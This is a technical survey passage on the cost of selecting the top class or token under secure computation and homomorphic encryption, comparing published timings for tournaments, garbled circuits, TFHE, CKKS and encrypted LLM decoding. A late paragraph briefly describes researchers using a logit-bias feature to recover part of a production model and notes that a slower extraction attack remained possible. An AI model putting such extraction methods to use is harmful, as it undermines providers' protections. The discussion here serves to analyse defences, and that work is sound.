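Arastehfard, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Lᵖ-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications*, built such a tournament. Their formula for the traffic of finding the maximum of K numbers with ℓ bits each is at most

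(K − 1) × ((λ + 16)(ℓ + 1) − 30) bits,

where λ is the security level, 128 bits. For 32-bit scores, this comes to 590 bytes per comparison. For 65,536 numbers they measured 33.26 MB, somewhat below the bound.

Their protocol returns shares of the largest value but not its position, so a classifier has to carry the class number along with each score. This adds a 40-byte selection step to each comparison but no extra rounds. At the end, the server sends its share of the winning class number to the customer, who learns only the label.

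The next table gives the times calculated from these counts for two networks. The fast one is the connection that Arastehfard and colleagues emulated on a single machine, with 51 gigabits per second and a ping of 0.033 milliseconds. The slow one has the 60-millisecond ping and the 9 megabytes per second at the low end of the connections between cloud regions in Mann and colleagues' survey. The times exclude computation and the encrypted reply that creates the shares.

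| Classes | Data | Rounds | Fast network | Slow network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 kB | 28 | 0.5 ms | 0.84 s |
| 1,000 | 0.63 MB | 70 | 1.3 ms | 2.2 s |
| 100,000 | 63 MB | 119 | 12 ms | 10.6 s |

Going from 10 to 1,000 classes multiplies the data by 111 but the time on the slow network by only 2.6, because nearly all of that time is waiting. Transfer time exceeds waiting time at roughly 50,000 classes, about the size of a language model's vocabulary. An implementation that waits a full network round trip in each round of the protocol would wait up to twice as long.

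On the fast network, computation matters more than either. Arastehfard and colleagues needed 364 milliseconds for 65,536 numbers on a 64-thread server, while sending the data over the link takes about 5 milliseconds. At the same rate, computation for 100,000 classes would take about half a second. For ten classes, the formula probably underestimates the data sent, because it leaves out the start-up exchange for oblivious transfer, which can take more data than nine comparisons.

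The order of the comparisons matters even when network latency is very low. Arastehfard and colleagues computed a norm that is essentially a maximum over 65,536 values. This took 462 seconds with the sequential maximum from two inference libraries and 0.69 seconds with their tournament version. The tournament is faster partly because it waits less on the network and partly because it lets the processors work on many comparisons at once.

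### Trading rounds for data

On a slow network, sending more data in fewer rounds can be faster. In the all-pairs method, for example, the parties compare every pair of classes, then multiply each class's results together to find the winner. With 10 classes, the 45 comparisons take 9 rounds.

Garbled circuits reduce the rounds further, to a number that doesn't depend on K. The circuit adds the shares and finds the top class. Mann and colleagues put the traffic for each AND gate at twice the security level, or 32 bytes, and for XOR gates at none. Adding two 32-bit shares, comparing two scores and selecting the larger takes about 96 AND gates per class. With the encrypted inputs, that comes to about 5 kB per class, eight times as much as the tournament.

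The times on the slow network, again without computation, are:

| Classes | One after another | All pairs | Tournament | Garbled circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 s | 0.27 s | 0.84 s | 0.07 s |
| 1,000 | 3.5 minutes | 35 s | 2.2 s | 0.63 s |
| 100,000 | 5.8 hours | 4 days | 10.6 s | 57 s |

By this count, garbled circuits are fastest up to about 5,000 classes, and the tournament is fastest above that. There is therefore little reason to use a tournament for a ten-class classifier when the parties are in different regions, although most recent work on secure inference focuses on the comparisons that a tournament uses.

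Most of the tournament's data goes into preparing oblivious transfers. Mann and colleagues report that "silent" methods, which expand short matching seeds into many transfers, cut the traffic per random transfer from 128 bits to 0.1 bits when preparing ten million. With these methods, according to Balla, comparing two b-bit numbers in Cheetah takes about 11b bits of traffic, or 44 bytes for 32-bit scores. If the selection step shrinks in the same way, the data for 100,000 classes falls from 63 MB to about 6 MB and the time on the slow network falls from 10.6 to about 4 seconds, while the number of rounds stays at 119.

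Balla's own protocol reduces the traffic further, to under 8b bits, by working on single bits and combining them one after another instead of in a tree. For 1,000 classes, this saves about 12 kB compared with Cheetah. But each level of the tournament then takes over 30 rounds instead of 7, which adds up to about 10 seconds on the slow network. Balla therefore suggests switching between the two versions depending on the network.

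TAMI-MPC, a protocol by Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues, reduces the number of rounds by using trusted hardware, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Normally the parties combine pieces in a tree because each multiplication needs the result of the one before. TAMI-MPC multiplies all the bits at once. Each bit gets a random mask, and the parties hold shares of every possible product of the masks in advance. After they reveal the masked bits, they can finish without further messages. Three bits need seven such products, and each further bit roughly doubles the number, so preparing them the ordinary way would take a lot of communication. Instead, the hardware on both sides generates them from the same seed.

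Using hardware only for preparation, before the customer's input arrives, cuts a comparison from five rounds to two and a tournament over 100,000 classes from 119 rounds to 68. The protocol stays secure if someone breaks into the hardware after the input arrives, but a break-in during the preparation could expose the masks and, through them, the model's weights.

*Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (2026) uses a dealer instead of hardware. The dealer picks a random number r and gives the parties shares of r and of each of its bits. The parties reveal x + r, which looks random to them, and use the shared bits to work out whether x is large or small. The dealer knows r, so it could recover x if it learned x + r from any party.

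### Returning the top k

If a service returns several candidates, the traffic depends on how many comparisons it takes to select them. The top-3 selection network of Cong and colleagues uses 2,555 comparators for 1,024 classes, with at most 27 in sequence. As an interactive protocol, it would take about 1.6 MB, 189 rounds, and 5.8 seconds on the slow network, compared with 0.64 MB, 70 rounds, and 2.2 seconds for finding only the top class. Each comparator has to output the smaller number as well as the larger, but this adds no traffic because each party can compute its share of the smaller number by subtracting its share of the larger from its share of the sum.

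Verma, Mathuria and Dasgupta designed their protocol for encrypted top-k selection for recommendation (*Efficient Privacy Preserving Top-k Recommendation using Homomorphic Sorting*, 2022). Madabushi and colleagues used it as a baseline for protecting a classifier's scores, with k = 5. They describe it as returning an encrypted sorting of the top k confidence scores, and say it preserves accuracy but is not computationally lightweight. Their brief description omits who decrypts the result, although this determines whom the method protects.

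Recommendation and classification also differ in what the recipient should learn. A shop that recommends five products wants the customer to see them in order, but a classifier meant to release only a label leaks information if it reveals an ordered list of its top five classes. That list carries up to 15 bits with 10 classes and 50 bits with 1,000, compared with 3.3 and 10 bits for a label. One of the five datasets that Madabushi and colleagues used has two classes, so a top-five list would contain the full ranking.

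An older design for databases, *Top-k Query Processing on Encrypted Databases with Strong Security Guarantees* (2015), uses two servers. The data owner sorts each column in advance, then encrypts and permutes the sorted lists. To answer a query, one server reads down the encrypted lists and keeps a list of candidates, stopping when k of them meet a halting condition, which can happen long before it has read every record. A classifier can't benefit from this early stop because its scores are new for every input and so can't be sorted in advance.

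### Servers that don't collude

A service can also keep the customer out of the comparisons. In one arrangement that Mann and colleagues describe, the customer splits the input into shares, sends them to two servers and waits while the servers run the protocol. This suits phones, which otherwise have to stay connected throughout. The network delay then depends on the ping between the servers. If that ping is 1 millisecond, the 119 rounds for 100,000 classes take 60 milliseconds instead of 3.6 seconds.

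The servers must not collude, because they could add their shares together and read the input and all the scores. Mann and colleagues suggest that two competing cloud providers could run them. Some systems add a third party that prepares the random numbers but takes no part in the prediction, and it must not collude with either server.

Arastehfard and colleagues, Balla and the 2015 database design all assume that the parties follow the protocol. The traffic and round counts above depend on that assumption, and a customer who deviates may learn more than the label. Protocols that remain secure when a party deviates are slower. Mann and colleagues describe a conversion that makes each party sign its messages with special hardware, and it made predictions take about three times as long.

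## Timings of the output step alone

Operation counts show how the work grows with the number of classes, K, but not how long each operation or the setup takes. Madabushi and colleagues timed three ways of protecting scores at the same four class counts, from 10 to 10,000. They used randomly generated confidence scores and ran each method without a model.

The three methods were order-preserving noise, order-preserving encryption (OPE) and the encrypted top-5 sorting of Verma, Mathuria and Dasgupta.

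| Method | 10 classes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving noise | 1.6 ms | 3.8 ms | 12.0 ms | 145.4 ms |
| OPE | 17.2 ms | 52.5 ms | 463.5 ms | 6.95 s |
| Top-5 homomorphic sorting | 7 min | 25 min | 40 min | 106 min |

The growth exponents between these class counts are:

| Method | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving noise | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.65 |
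| OPE | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| Top-5 homomorphic sorting | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Over the whole range, the time grew about 400-fold for OPE and 91-fold for noise, but only 15-fold for homomorphic sorting, which was the slowest method.

Madabushi and colleagues conclude that all the baselines are efficient with 10 classes and that the encryption-based methods become increasingly inefficient as K grows. This holds for OPE, which took 11 times as long as noise at 10 classes and 48 times as long at 10,000, but not for homomorphic sorting. Homomorphic sorting took seven minutes with 10 classes, which is far too long to wait for a prediction, so its fixed running time alone rules it out. It also became less slow relative to noise as K grew, taking about 260,000 times as long at 10 classes and 44,000 times as long at 10,000.

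The exponent measures growth relative to the starting time, so a method with a low exponent can still take much longer for each added class. Between 1,000 and 10,000 classes, each additional class added about 0.015 milliseconds to the noise method, 0.7 milliseconds to OPE and 440 milliseconds to homomorphic sorting. If the exponents for this range held at larger sizes, OPE would take as long as homomorphic sorting at around 85 million classes, where both would take more than three days.

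If a service allows one second for the output step, the same kind of interpolation gives a limit of about 1,900 classes for OPE. Noise would stay below one second up to roughly 59,000 classes. For a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, the output step would take about 0.8 seconds per token with noise, 46 seconds with OPE and three and a half hours with homomorphic sorting. These three times are extrapolated to five times the largest number of classes measured, and the exponents for noise and OPE were still rising at that largest number.

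Both of the faster methods make the coordinator do much more computation than necessary. An ordinary processor sorts 10,000 numbers in about a millisecond, so a coordinator that sends plain ranks could avoid nearly all of the seven seconds that OPE takes.

### How far to trust the seven minutes

It is unclear what the seven minutes measure. Madabushi and colleagues also report that training with the homomorphic baseline took about 20 minutes per epoch (one pass through the training data) on datasets with tens of thousands of samples, which is why they left it out of their attack experiments. But if protecting one ten-class prediction takes seven minutes, fewer than three predictions could be protected in 20 minutes, and protecting 50,000 one at a time would take about eight months.

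One explanation is that each timing covers a large batch of score lists. Another is that the training runs encrypted only a small share of the outputs. Madabushi and colleagues do not state how many lists each timing covers, so the absolute times for all three methods are uncertain. The growth exponents are more reliable if the number of lists was the same for every K.

The hardware used for each timing is also uncertain. The experiments ran on a shared cluster with four types of NVIDIA graphics processor, and each job used whichever was available. Madabushi and colleagues do not name a central processor, although software for OPE and homomorphic encryption often runs on one. If the timings for different class counts came from different machines, that could explain why the exponents for homomorphic sorting fall from 0.55 to 0.20 and then rise to 0.42.

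Random scores probably had little effect on the time for homomorphic sorting, because a server that cannot read its inputs has to perform the same operations whatever their values. But they matter for correctness, since random lists contain many near-ties that an approximate comparison can get wrong. The benchmark results do not include how often the method returned the right five classes.

The OPE benchmark used random scores, which seldom tie. Trained classifiers commonly produce ties, and one with 10,000 classes can produce thousands of scores that round to zero. The benchmark's frequency-hiding scheme could take a different amount of time on such a list.

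The benchmark also leaves out communication. This hardly matters for noise or OPE, which release one number per class. At four bytes each, 10,000 numbers take 40 kilobytes, which the slow network of the previous section would transfer in about 4 milliseconds. Homomorphic sorting uses much larger ciphertexts, and any additional exchanges between the parties would add to the 106 minutes.

Finally, the homomorphic baseline comes from work on recommender systems, and published timings for finding only the top class are much shorter.

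### Selecting the winner of an encrypted vote

Grivet Sébert, Pinot and colleagues (2020), in *SPEED*, timed an argmax under TFHE for a system in which data holders such as hospitals help train a shared model. Each holder has a model trained on its own records. To label a public image, each holder's model votes for a class, and the holders add noise to the votes and encrypt them. A server adds up the encrypted votes and uses the argmax to select the class with the most. The recipient of the shared model holds the secret key, decrypts the winning label and uses it for training.

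Grivet Sébert and colleagues had the server return only the label, although returning all the vote totals and letting the recipient find the largest would have required only encrypted additions. They accepted the slower output step because releasing the totals would have given much worse differential privacy guarantees. A classifier service might accept a slower output step for the same reason.

For 10 classes, one argmax took just under 4 seconds on an Intel Core i7-6600U, a 2015 laptop processor, without parallelism. A thousand predictions took 65 minutes. Comparing the classes took nearly all of the time, which did not depend on the votes.

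The server compares each class with every other class, which takes K(K − 1) bootstrappings for K classes if it runs every comparison in both directions. It then needs one more per class to check whether that class won all its comparisons, for a total of K². With 10 classes, that is 100 bootstrappings of about 39 milliseconds each. At the same speed, the argmax would take 6.5 minutes for 100 classes, 11 hours for 1,000 and 45 days for 10,000.

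These estimates are probably too low for large K because the last check has to distinguish K − 1 wins from K − 2. Telling 999 from 998 with 1,000 classes requires slower, more precise bootstrapping than telling 9 from 8 with 10 classes.

A selection network avoids most of these comparisons. Each comparator needs at least one bootstrapping, which takes 39 milliseconds, so the top-3 network described earlier would take at least 1.7 minutes for 1,024 classes and 27 minutes for 16,384. The real times would be several times longer because each comparator also has to pass on the scores and labels. The work would grow almost linearly with K, whereas the work in SPEED's method grows with K squared.

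Grivet Sébert and colleagues also measured how often the encrypted argmax agreed with an ordinary one. They agreed 99.4% of the time on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 90% of the time when the votes were replaced with random ones. With 250 voters and 10 classes, random voting gives each class about 25 votes, so the top two classes are often only a vote or two apart, and the noise in the ciphertexts can reverse their order.

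The paper treats 90% as a lower bound for any other dataset, and adds that different settings could raise it but would take more time. The bound is only convincing for 10 classes. With 100 classes, the same 250 random votes would average 2.5 per class and produce many more ties and near-ties.

### Flat times for short lists under CKKS

Mazzone and colleagues used the grid that compares all pairs at once to rank 128 numbers in 5.76 seconds, find the position of the largest or smallest in 12.83 seconds, and sort the list in 78.64 seconds. Finding the top class took about twice as long as ranking because it needs another comparison to pick out the highest rank. Sorting took about six times as long as finding the top class, so a published sorting time can greatly overstate how long it takes to find a label.

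Rovida and colleagues sorted 128 numbers, at their finer resolution of 0.001, in about 22 seconds using a single thread of a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip. Their parameters provide at least 128 bits of security, and the computation needed about 3 GB of memory. In their tests, the circuit correctly sorted random lists, evenly spaced numbers at the minimum distance and lists of identical numbers.

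It is hard to know how much of this improvement comes from the algorithm, because Rovida and colleagues timed their method on a laptop but took the earlier method's times from another team's tests on an Intel Xeon Gold 6226R server. They attribute most of the improvement to using a ring half the size.

The more useful result for classifiers is that the time varied by a few seconds at most for lists of 8 to 128 numbers. The growth exponent over this range is therefore close to zero.

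This happens because most of the work depends on the smallest gap between numbers that the circuit has to detect, which is fixed in advance. To separate numbers 0.001 apart, Rovida and colleagues approximated the comparison with a polynomial of degree 2,031 for lists of every length. Only the polynomial that tests the ranks depends on the list's length, K, and its degree rose from 59 for 8 numbers to 495 for 64 and 128. A polynomial of degree d takes roughly √d multiplications between ciphertexts, so the comparison takes about 45 at every length and the rank test takes between 8 and 22.

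The precision of the comparison affects the time more than the number of classes does. At a resolution of 0.01, a polynomial of degree 495 was enough, which cuts the comparison's multiplications by about half. A provider whose classifier usually scores one class well above the rest could therefore save more time by using a coarser comparison than by removing classes.

The flat times measure how long one customer waits, not how many predictions a server can make in a given time. A list of 16 scores occupies 16 × 16 = 256 slots, so 128 such lists fit into a ciphertext with 32,768 slots. A list of 128 scores occupies 16,384 slots, so only two fit. If a full ciphertext took 22 seconds in both cases, the average would be 0.17 seconds per prediction with 16 classes and 11 seconds with 128. This average grows with the square of the number of classes, even though the wait stays constant. As with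 Phoenix, only a single key holder who submits many inputs together can get the lower average.

TFHE has no such packing, so 128 ten-class predictions at the speed measured for SPEED would take more than eight minutes of processor time. CKKS could finish them together in 22 seconds, but a customer who needs only one prediction would wait five or six times longer than with TFHE. Which scheme is faster for a small classifier therefore depends on whether its inputs arrive one at a time or in batches.

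The flat range ends soon after 128 classes, partly because of the number of slots and partly because of the limit on the ciphertext modulus. For 128-bit security, the ring that Rovida and colleagues used allows a modulus of roughly 1,772 bits. Their fine-resolution circuit for 64 numbers used 1,700 bits, and each level takes 38, so only one more level would fit. For 128 numbers, they changed a setting, which reduced the total to 1,656 bits. A deeper circuit for longer lists would probably need a larger ring, which would slow down every operation.

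Their sorting network for longer lists handles up to 8,192 numbers in a single ciphertext, but the server has to bootstrap after each layer. Sorting K numbers takes log₂K × (log₂K + 1)/2 layers, which is 28 for 128 numbers and 91 for 8,192. If each layer takes the same time, sorting 64 times as many numbers takes 3.3 times as long, so time grows roughly as K^0.28 over this range.

In their tests, this network was orders of magnitude faster than a CKKS sorting network that Hong and colleagues published in 2021, but it did not significantly improve on the method of Mazzone and colleagues. The measured times also exclude the extra comparisons a classifier would need to carry the labels along.

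### Why other methods take seconds

The published homomorphic times differ by a factor of more than a thousand, although all the lists have 10 to 512 entries:

| Source of the method | Task | Classes | Time | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grivet Sébert and colleagues | Top class, TFHE | 10 | Just under 4 s | Laptop, one thread |
| Mazzone and colleagues | Top class, CKKS | 128 | 12.83 s | 64-thread machine |
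| Rovida and colleagues | Full sort, CKKS | 128 | About 22 s | Laptop, one thread |
| Verma, Mathuria and Dasgupta, timed by Madabushi and colleagues | Top 5 in order | 10 and 100 | 7 and 25 min | Not named |
| Hong and colleagues, cited by Rovida and colleagues | Full sort, CKKS | 512 | About 150 min (estimate) | AMD Ryzen 9 3950X |

At 10 classes, the method in SPEED, running on an old laptop processor, took about a hundredth of the time reported for the top-5 baseline. At 100 classes, the baseline took 25 minutes, while Mazzone and colleagues found the top class among 128 in 13 seconds. Rovida and colleagues' method is also much faster than the baseline, even though it does more, sorting the complete list.

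Ordering five candidates takes more comparisons than finding one, but Rovida and colleagues' result shows that this can explain only a small part of the difference. The rest is most likely due to the algorithm's age. Hong and colleagues' sorting network, published a year before Verma, Mathuria and Dasgupta's method, needed about two and a half hours and more than 23 GB of memory to sort 512 numbers. Times of seven to 106 minutes are in line with that generation of methods, which compared and swapped entries in many successive steps.

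The growth in the baseline's time fits this explanation. A sorting network like the one Rovida and colleagues built has 10 layers for 16 numbers, 28 for 128, 55 for 1,024 and 105 for 16,384. If the baseline's time were proportional to the number of layers, starting at 7 minutes for 10 classes, it would take 20 minutes for 100 classes, 39 for 1,000 and 74 for 10,000. The reported times were 25, 40 and 106 minutes. This doesn't establish how the baseline works, and batching or a slow implementation could also account for some of the time.

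The faster methods lose their advantage as K grows. Mazzone and colleagues claim a benefit for lists of up to the order of a thousand elements, and a rough calculation from their timings agrees. It assumes that the server splits the scores into blocks of 128, that comparing two blocks takes as long as ranking one, and that the server handles the blocks one after another without needing finer resolution. The next table sets the results beside the estimates from SPEED's timing and the measured baseline:

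| Classes | Top class, TFHE all pairs | Top class, CKKS ranking | Top-5 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 s | At most 13 s | 7 min |
| 100 | 6.5 min | 13 s | 25 min |
| 1,000 | 11 hours | 4.4 min | 40 min |
| 10,000 | 45 days | 5.2 hours | 106 min |

The all-pairs TFHE method becomes slower than the baseline at about 200 classes, and CKKS ranking at about 5,000. The baseline's low exponent therefore gives it an advantage at large K, but there all the methods are too slow for a customer who is waiting for an answer. More processors would speed up the all-pairs methods, since their comparisons can run in parallel. With perfect parallelism across 64 machines, CKKS ranking would take about five minutes instead of 5.2 hours.

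Those limits apply to a server that works alone. The interactive tournament described in the previous section took less than half a second for 65,536 numbers on a fast network.

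## Costs in complete systems and public services

A customer waits for the whole prediction, so the importance of the output step depends on how long the rest of the model takes under encryption. A 13-second argmax is more than half the wait if the rest of the model takes ten seconds, but less than 1% of it if the rest takes an hour.

### Two ten-class networks

Zhang, Duan and Lu, in *An Efficient Homomorphic Argmax Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Neural Networks*, timed both parts. They ran two small image classifiers under CKKS, one image at a time, on a ten-core Intel Core i9-10900X with 256 GB of memory. The first has two fully connected layers and classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST. The second has three and classifies the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten kinds of object.

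Each network ran in three versions. In one, the program decrypts the scores and then picks the largest. The other two select the top class under encryption, either with Phoenix's argmax, which compares the scores with every rotation of themselves, or with the authors' own tree-structured tournament. The percentages give the part of each total that the encrypted argmax added:

| Dataset | Scores decrypted first | Phoenix's argmax | Tree-structured argmax |
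|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 249 s | 428 s (42%) | 359 s (31%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,315 s | 2,494 s (7%) | 2,425 s (5%) |

Phoenix's argmax added 179 seconds to each network's running time, and the tournament added 110 seconds. This matches the operation counts, because the argmax receives ten encrypted scores whichever network produced them. The share of running time spent on these methods ranges from 5% to 42%, mainly because one network is much slower than the other.

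The 58% cut in inference latency reported in the abstract for the better argmax comes from a separate test of the argmax alone on 16 random values, where the time fell from 285 to 120 seconds. Whole predictions took 16% less time on MNIST and 3% less on CIFAR-10. Testing on 16 values also suits the tournament, which needs the number of values to be a power of two and so pads ten classes to 16, while Phoenix does less work for ten classes than for 16.

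Zhang, Duan and Lu also report slightly higher accuracy with their argmax than with Phoenix's, 94.1% against 93.9% on MNIST. They tested five groups of 128 images, so the gap is about one image.

The tournament's timing is hard to reconcile with the stated 128-bit security level. With the published settings, each comparison appears to use 28 levels of about 50 bits, and 16 classes need four such comparisons in sequence, plus a shallower final one. That adds up to roughly 6,400 bits of modulus, but a ring of the size used allows about 3,500. The paper lists bootstrapping, which would avoid the limit, as future work. Phoenix's circuit needs about 2,250 bits, which fits. A secure version of the tournament would probably take longer than 110 seconds, so the Phoenix timings are safer to rely on.

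### Why ten classes say little about a thousand

Phoenix's argmax took about 18 seconds per class in both tests, 285 seconds for 16 values and 179 for ten. If that rate held, it would take half an hour for 100 classes and five hours for 1,000. The argmax's share of the CIFAR-10 network's total running time would rise from 7% to 44% with 100 classes and 89% with 1,000. These estimates are low because Phoenix also needs finer comparisons as the number of classes grows.

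The tournament would need 11 sign evaluations for 1,024 classes. At the measured speed, these would take a little over four minutes, or about 10% of the total, before any bootstrapping. With ten classes, the two methods differ by about a minute in a prediction that takes 40 minutes. With 1,000 classes, a prediction would take under an hour with the tournament and most of a working day with the other method.

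The CIFAR-10 classifier got only about 45% of its images right. A useful classifier with 1,000 classes would also need a far larger and slower network, which would push the argmax share back down. The extrapolated percentages therefore describe one small network in which only the last step grows, and they can't be used to estimate the share in a production model.

### Choosing a token that nobody can read

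Among models in common use, language models have the most classes. GPT-2 selects from 50,257 tokens and Llama 3 from 128,256, and they repeat the selection for every token they write. Each selected token must also be fed back into the model. Ordinarily, its number is used to look up a row in the embedding table, where each row is the list of values that represents one token inside the model. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) points out that the server can't look up the row under encryption because the number stays encrypted.

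The simplest way around this is to involve the client at every token. The server sends the encrypted scores, and the client decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts the token's embedding and sends it back. The client then sees the score of every token in the vocabulary.

*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents AR-HE, a system that runs the whole token-generation loop on the server. The client sends an encrypted prompt and can then go offline. For each token, the server computes the encrypted scores and applies an argmax, which gives an encrypted list with a value near 1 for the chosen token and near 0 for the rest. It multiplies this list by the whole embedding table to get the encrypted embedding of the chosen token, then adds the result to the encrypted context. Because the server processes every row of the table, its operations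 don't reveal which row was chosen. At the end, the client receives the encrypted lists and decrypts them to get the tokens.

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, took 4,630 seconds (1.29 hours) on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor to process a 32-token prompt and produce the first token. Each further token took 544 seconds, a rate of 6.6 tokens an hour. The unoptimised version needed 4,715 seconds per token. The largest saving in bootstraps came from caching encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens, so that the server doesn't recompute them.

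### How much of the time goes on choosing

Kanpak and Unat estimated that the server would save 2.2% of its time per token if the client chose the tokens instead of the server. They calculated that the client would then have to stay online for 4.72 hours to receive 16 tokens.

Those figures seem to describe a slower version of the system. Sixteen tokens in 4.72 hours is about 1,060 seconds each, which matches a 2.2% reduction from the 1,086 seconds per token measured without the cache. The saving is then about 24 seconds per token. With the finished system's 544 seconds per token, the same saving would be about 4%, and the client would wait roughly three and a half hours, including the prompt.

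Staying online would also demand little of the client, which would decrypt four ciphertexts and encrypt one about every nine minutes. A phone could do that in the background, although it would have to stay reachable.

Vocabulary size has little effect on these times. Going from a 65-token vocabulary to GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, nearly 800 times as many classes, added 18 bootstraps per step, or about 7 seconds. The increase is small because of the argmax method, CutMax, which Avitan, Baruch and colleagues presented in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*. CutMax avoids comparisons by repeatedly rescaling the scores and raising them to a power until only the largest remains. On one H100, it took 3.37 seconds for 32,768 tokens and 4.61 seconds for 151,936, so time grew roughly as the 0.2 power of vocabulary size. It picked the right token for all 100 test prompts at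 each size.

CutMax is reported to be 24 to 35 times faster than the argmax in NEXUS, but this compares CutMax's time for one input with NEXUS's time for a batch of 32. NEXUS took 79 and 163 seconds per batch on four older A100 processors, or 2.5 and 5.1 seconds per input, which is close to CutMax's time for a single input. CutMax is much faster for one customer who is waiting, and it uses one processor instead of four, but a server with a full batch would gain far less than the reported ratio.

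Taking 5 to 24 seconds to choose a token seems short partly because the rest of the model is so slow, but faster systems for the model body already exist. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one H100. An earlier system, THOR, took 1,652 seconds with the same model, input and hardware. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.61 minutes per generated token for the same model on one A100.

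The 1.61 minutes equal 32 layers at 3.02 seconds each, which leaves no time for computing the scores or choosing a token. Kanpak and Unat confirm that the system receives its tokens from outside the encrypted computation. Adding an encrypted choice to these times gives the following shares:

| Model run | Time for the model | Share of a 5-second choice | Share of a 24-second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
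| GPT-2 small, one token (Kanpak and Unat) | 520 s | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt (Fan and colleagues) | 366 s | 1% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, one token (Yu and colleagues) | 97 s | 5% | 20% |

The shares are only rough, because the rows use different hardware and the 24 seconds come from a system with its own settings. They still show that the output step takes up a larger share of the time as the rest gets faster. For Llama-3-8B, Kanpak and Unat project at least 1,569 seconds per token in their own system, about 16 times the figure in the last row. Much of that gap comes from the difference in how many ciphertexts the two designs bootstrap in every layer.

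Graphics processors bring these times down to minutes. Yu and colleagues needed 478 seconds per layer on a 192-thread server processor, or more than four hours per token. Adding more graphics processors helps less. When Kanpak and Unat used two and then four H100s on a smaller model, the time per token fell by only 11% to 13% because most of the work has to run in sequence.

### Bytes per token

Sending the data takes little time compared with these running times. In AR-HE's layout, GPT-2's scores fill four ciphertexts and Llama 3's fill eight. At the smallest modulus in the parameter set, a ciphertext takes 0.84 MB, so the scores for one token take 3.3 MB for GPT-2 and 6.7 MB for Llama 3. If the client chooses the next token, it also sends back one encrypted embedding of at most 10.6 MB. The total for GPT-2 is then about 14 MB per token, which takes 1.5 seconds to send on the slow network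 from the earlier section. An interactive tournament over 100,000 tokens would send 63 MB.

Having the server choose each token removes the upload but not the download, because the server returns each choice as an encrypted list as long as the list of scores, with one value near one and the rest near zero. For sixteen GPT-2 tokens, the download at the end of the run is about 53 MB.

The evaluation keys are far larger than any of this. Kanpak and Unat list 19.7 GiB of keys, which the client has to send before the server can start. That takes about 39 minutes on the slow network, though a client can reuse the keys for later prompts.

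### What the client gives up

The server can't read its own output, so it can't detect when the answer is finished. AR-HE therefore generates a fixed number of tokens, set in advance by the client. If the client asks for 16 and the answer ends after six, the server spends another hour and a half generating tokens that the client throws away. A client that chooses its own tokens can stop when the answer ends.

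Mistakes also carry forward, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. In the longest tests that Kanpak and Unat describe, on a small character-level model, the encrypted run matched the unencrypted one for all 24 tokens on one prompt, all 16 on another and 5 of 8 on a third. They had picked the first prompt as one of the best of twenty they screened. When the top two scores are close, the encrypted argmax can return the second. All the models had random weights. That doesn't affect the timings, since the server runs the same operations whatever the weights are, but the tests don't show how often a trained model would produce such near-ties.

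An undecided choice can also cause errors without picking the wrong token. If the list holds 0.6 for one token and 0.4 for another, the server feeds back a blend of two embeddings that corresponds to no word. The token-ordering paper reorders the vocabulary so that similar tokens sit next to each other, which is meant to make such errors less harmful.

AR-HE always takes the highest-scoring token, while chatbots usually pick at random among likely ones. Avitan and colleagues have the server add noise to the encrypted scores before running CutMax once, so choosing at random takes almost no extra time.

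The security proof covers only the client's prompt and answer, against a server that follows the protocol. Kanpak and Unat state that it doesn't cover later requests that depend on decrypted results, which excludes an ordinary conversation where the client reads an answer and asks a follow-up. The guarantee also doesn't protect the model from a client who sends many queries. Choosing on the server keeps the full list of scores from the client, but the proof doesn't cover what the returned lists reveal.

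### Encryption that people already use

Apple uses homomorphic encryption on a large scale. In iOS 18, released in 2024, Live Caller ID Lookup lets an iPhone ask a server about an incoming number without revealing the number. Another feature, Enhanced Visual Search, identifies landmarks in a user's photos.

The landmark search resembles a classifier with a very large K. The phone computes an embedding of part of the photo, encrypts it and sends it to Apple. The server compares it with entries in an index by multiplying and adding encrypted numbers. The phone decrypts the results, and a small model on the phone picks the best match. To limit the work, the server searches only one section of the index. Apple uses decoy queries and a relay to make it harder to link a section to a person.

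Apple uses a user-held key. Letting the phone choose the match avoids encrypted comparisons, which take most of the time in an encrypted argmax. It also reveals little sensitive information, because the index describes famous places and Apple has no obvious reason to hide how closely a photo matches one of them. The feature is good evidence that encrypted scoring can work for millions of people, but it doesn't use encrypted selection and so provides no evidence about it.

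### Limits on scores in commercial interfaces

Companies that sell access to language models read the prompts and compute the scores unencrypted. They withhold scores by leaving them out of the reply, which takes practically no computation.

Public services vary in how much of the prediction output they leave out. As of 2025, OpenAI's chat interface could return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 200,000, but its reasoning models generally returned none. Anthropic's interface returned only text. These limits change with new models and may not describe every service in 2026. They are much tighter than in 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues found that major services returned precise confidence values for their classifiers.

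A provider's choice to return or withhold scores does not show whether an attack would succeed with or without them. A company might withhold scores to stop competitors from training on them, to keep its interface simple, or because few customers ask for them. A company that still returns 20 scores may have judged the risk small, or may have customers who need them.

OpenAI used to let customers add a bias to any token's score and see the effect in the returned log-probabilities, so they could pull unlikely tokens into the visible list and read their scores. After researchers used this in 2024 to recover part of a production model, OpenAI responded by stopping the bias from affecting the log-probabilities. Customers could still use the bias to change which token the model picked, so a slower attack that uses only the chosen tokens remained possible.

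## Attack experiments: inferring private data from protected outputs

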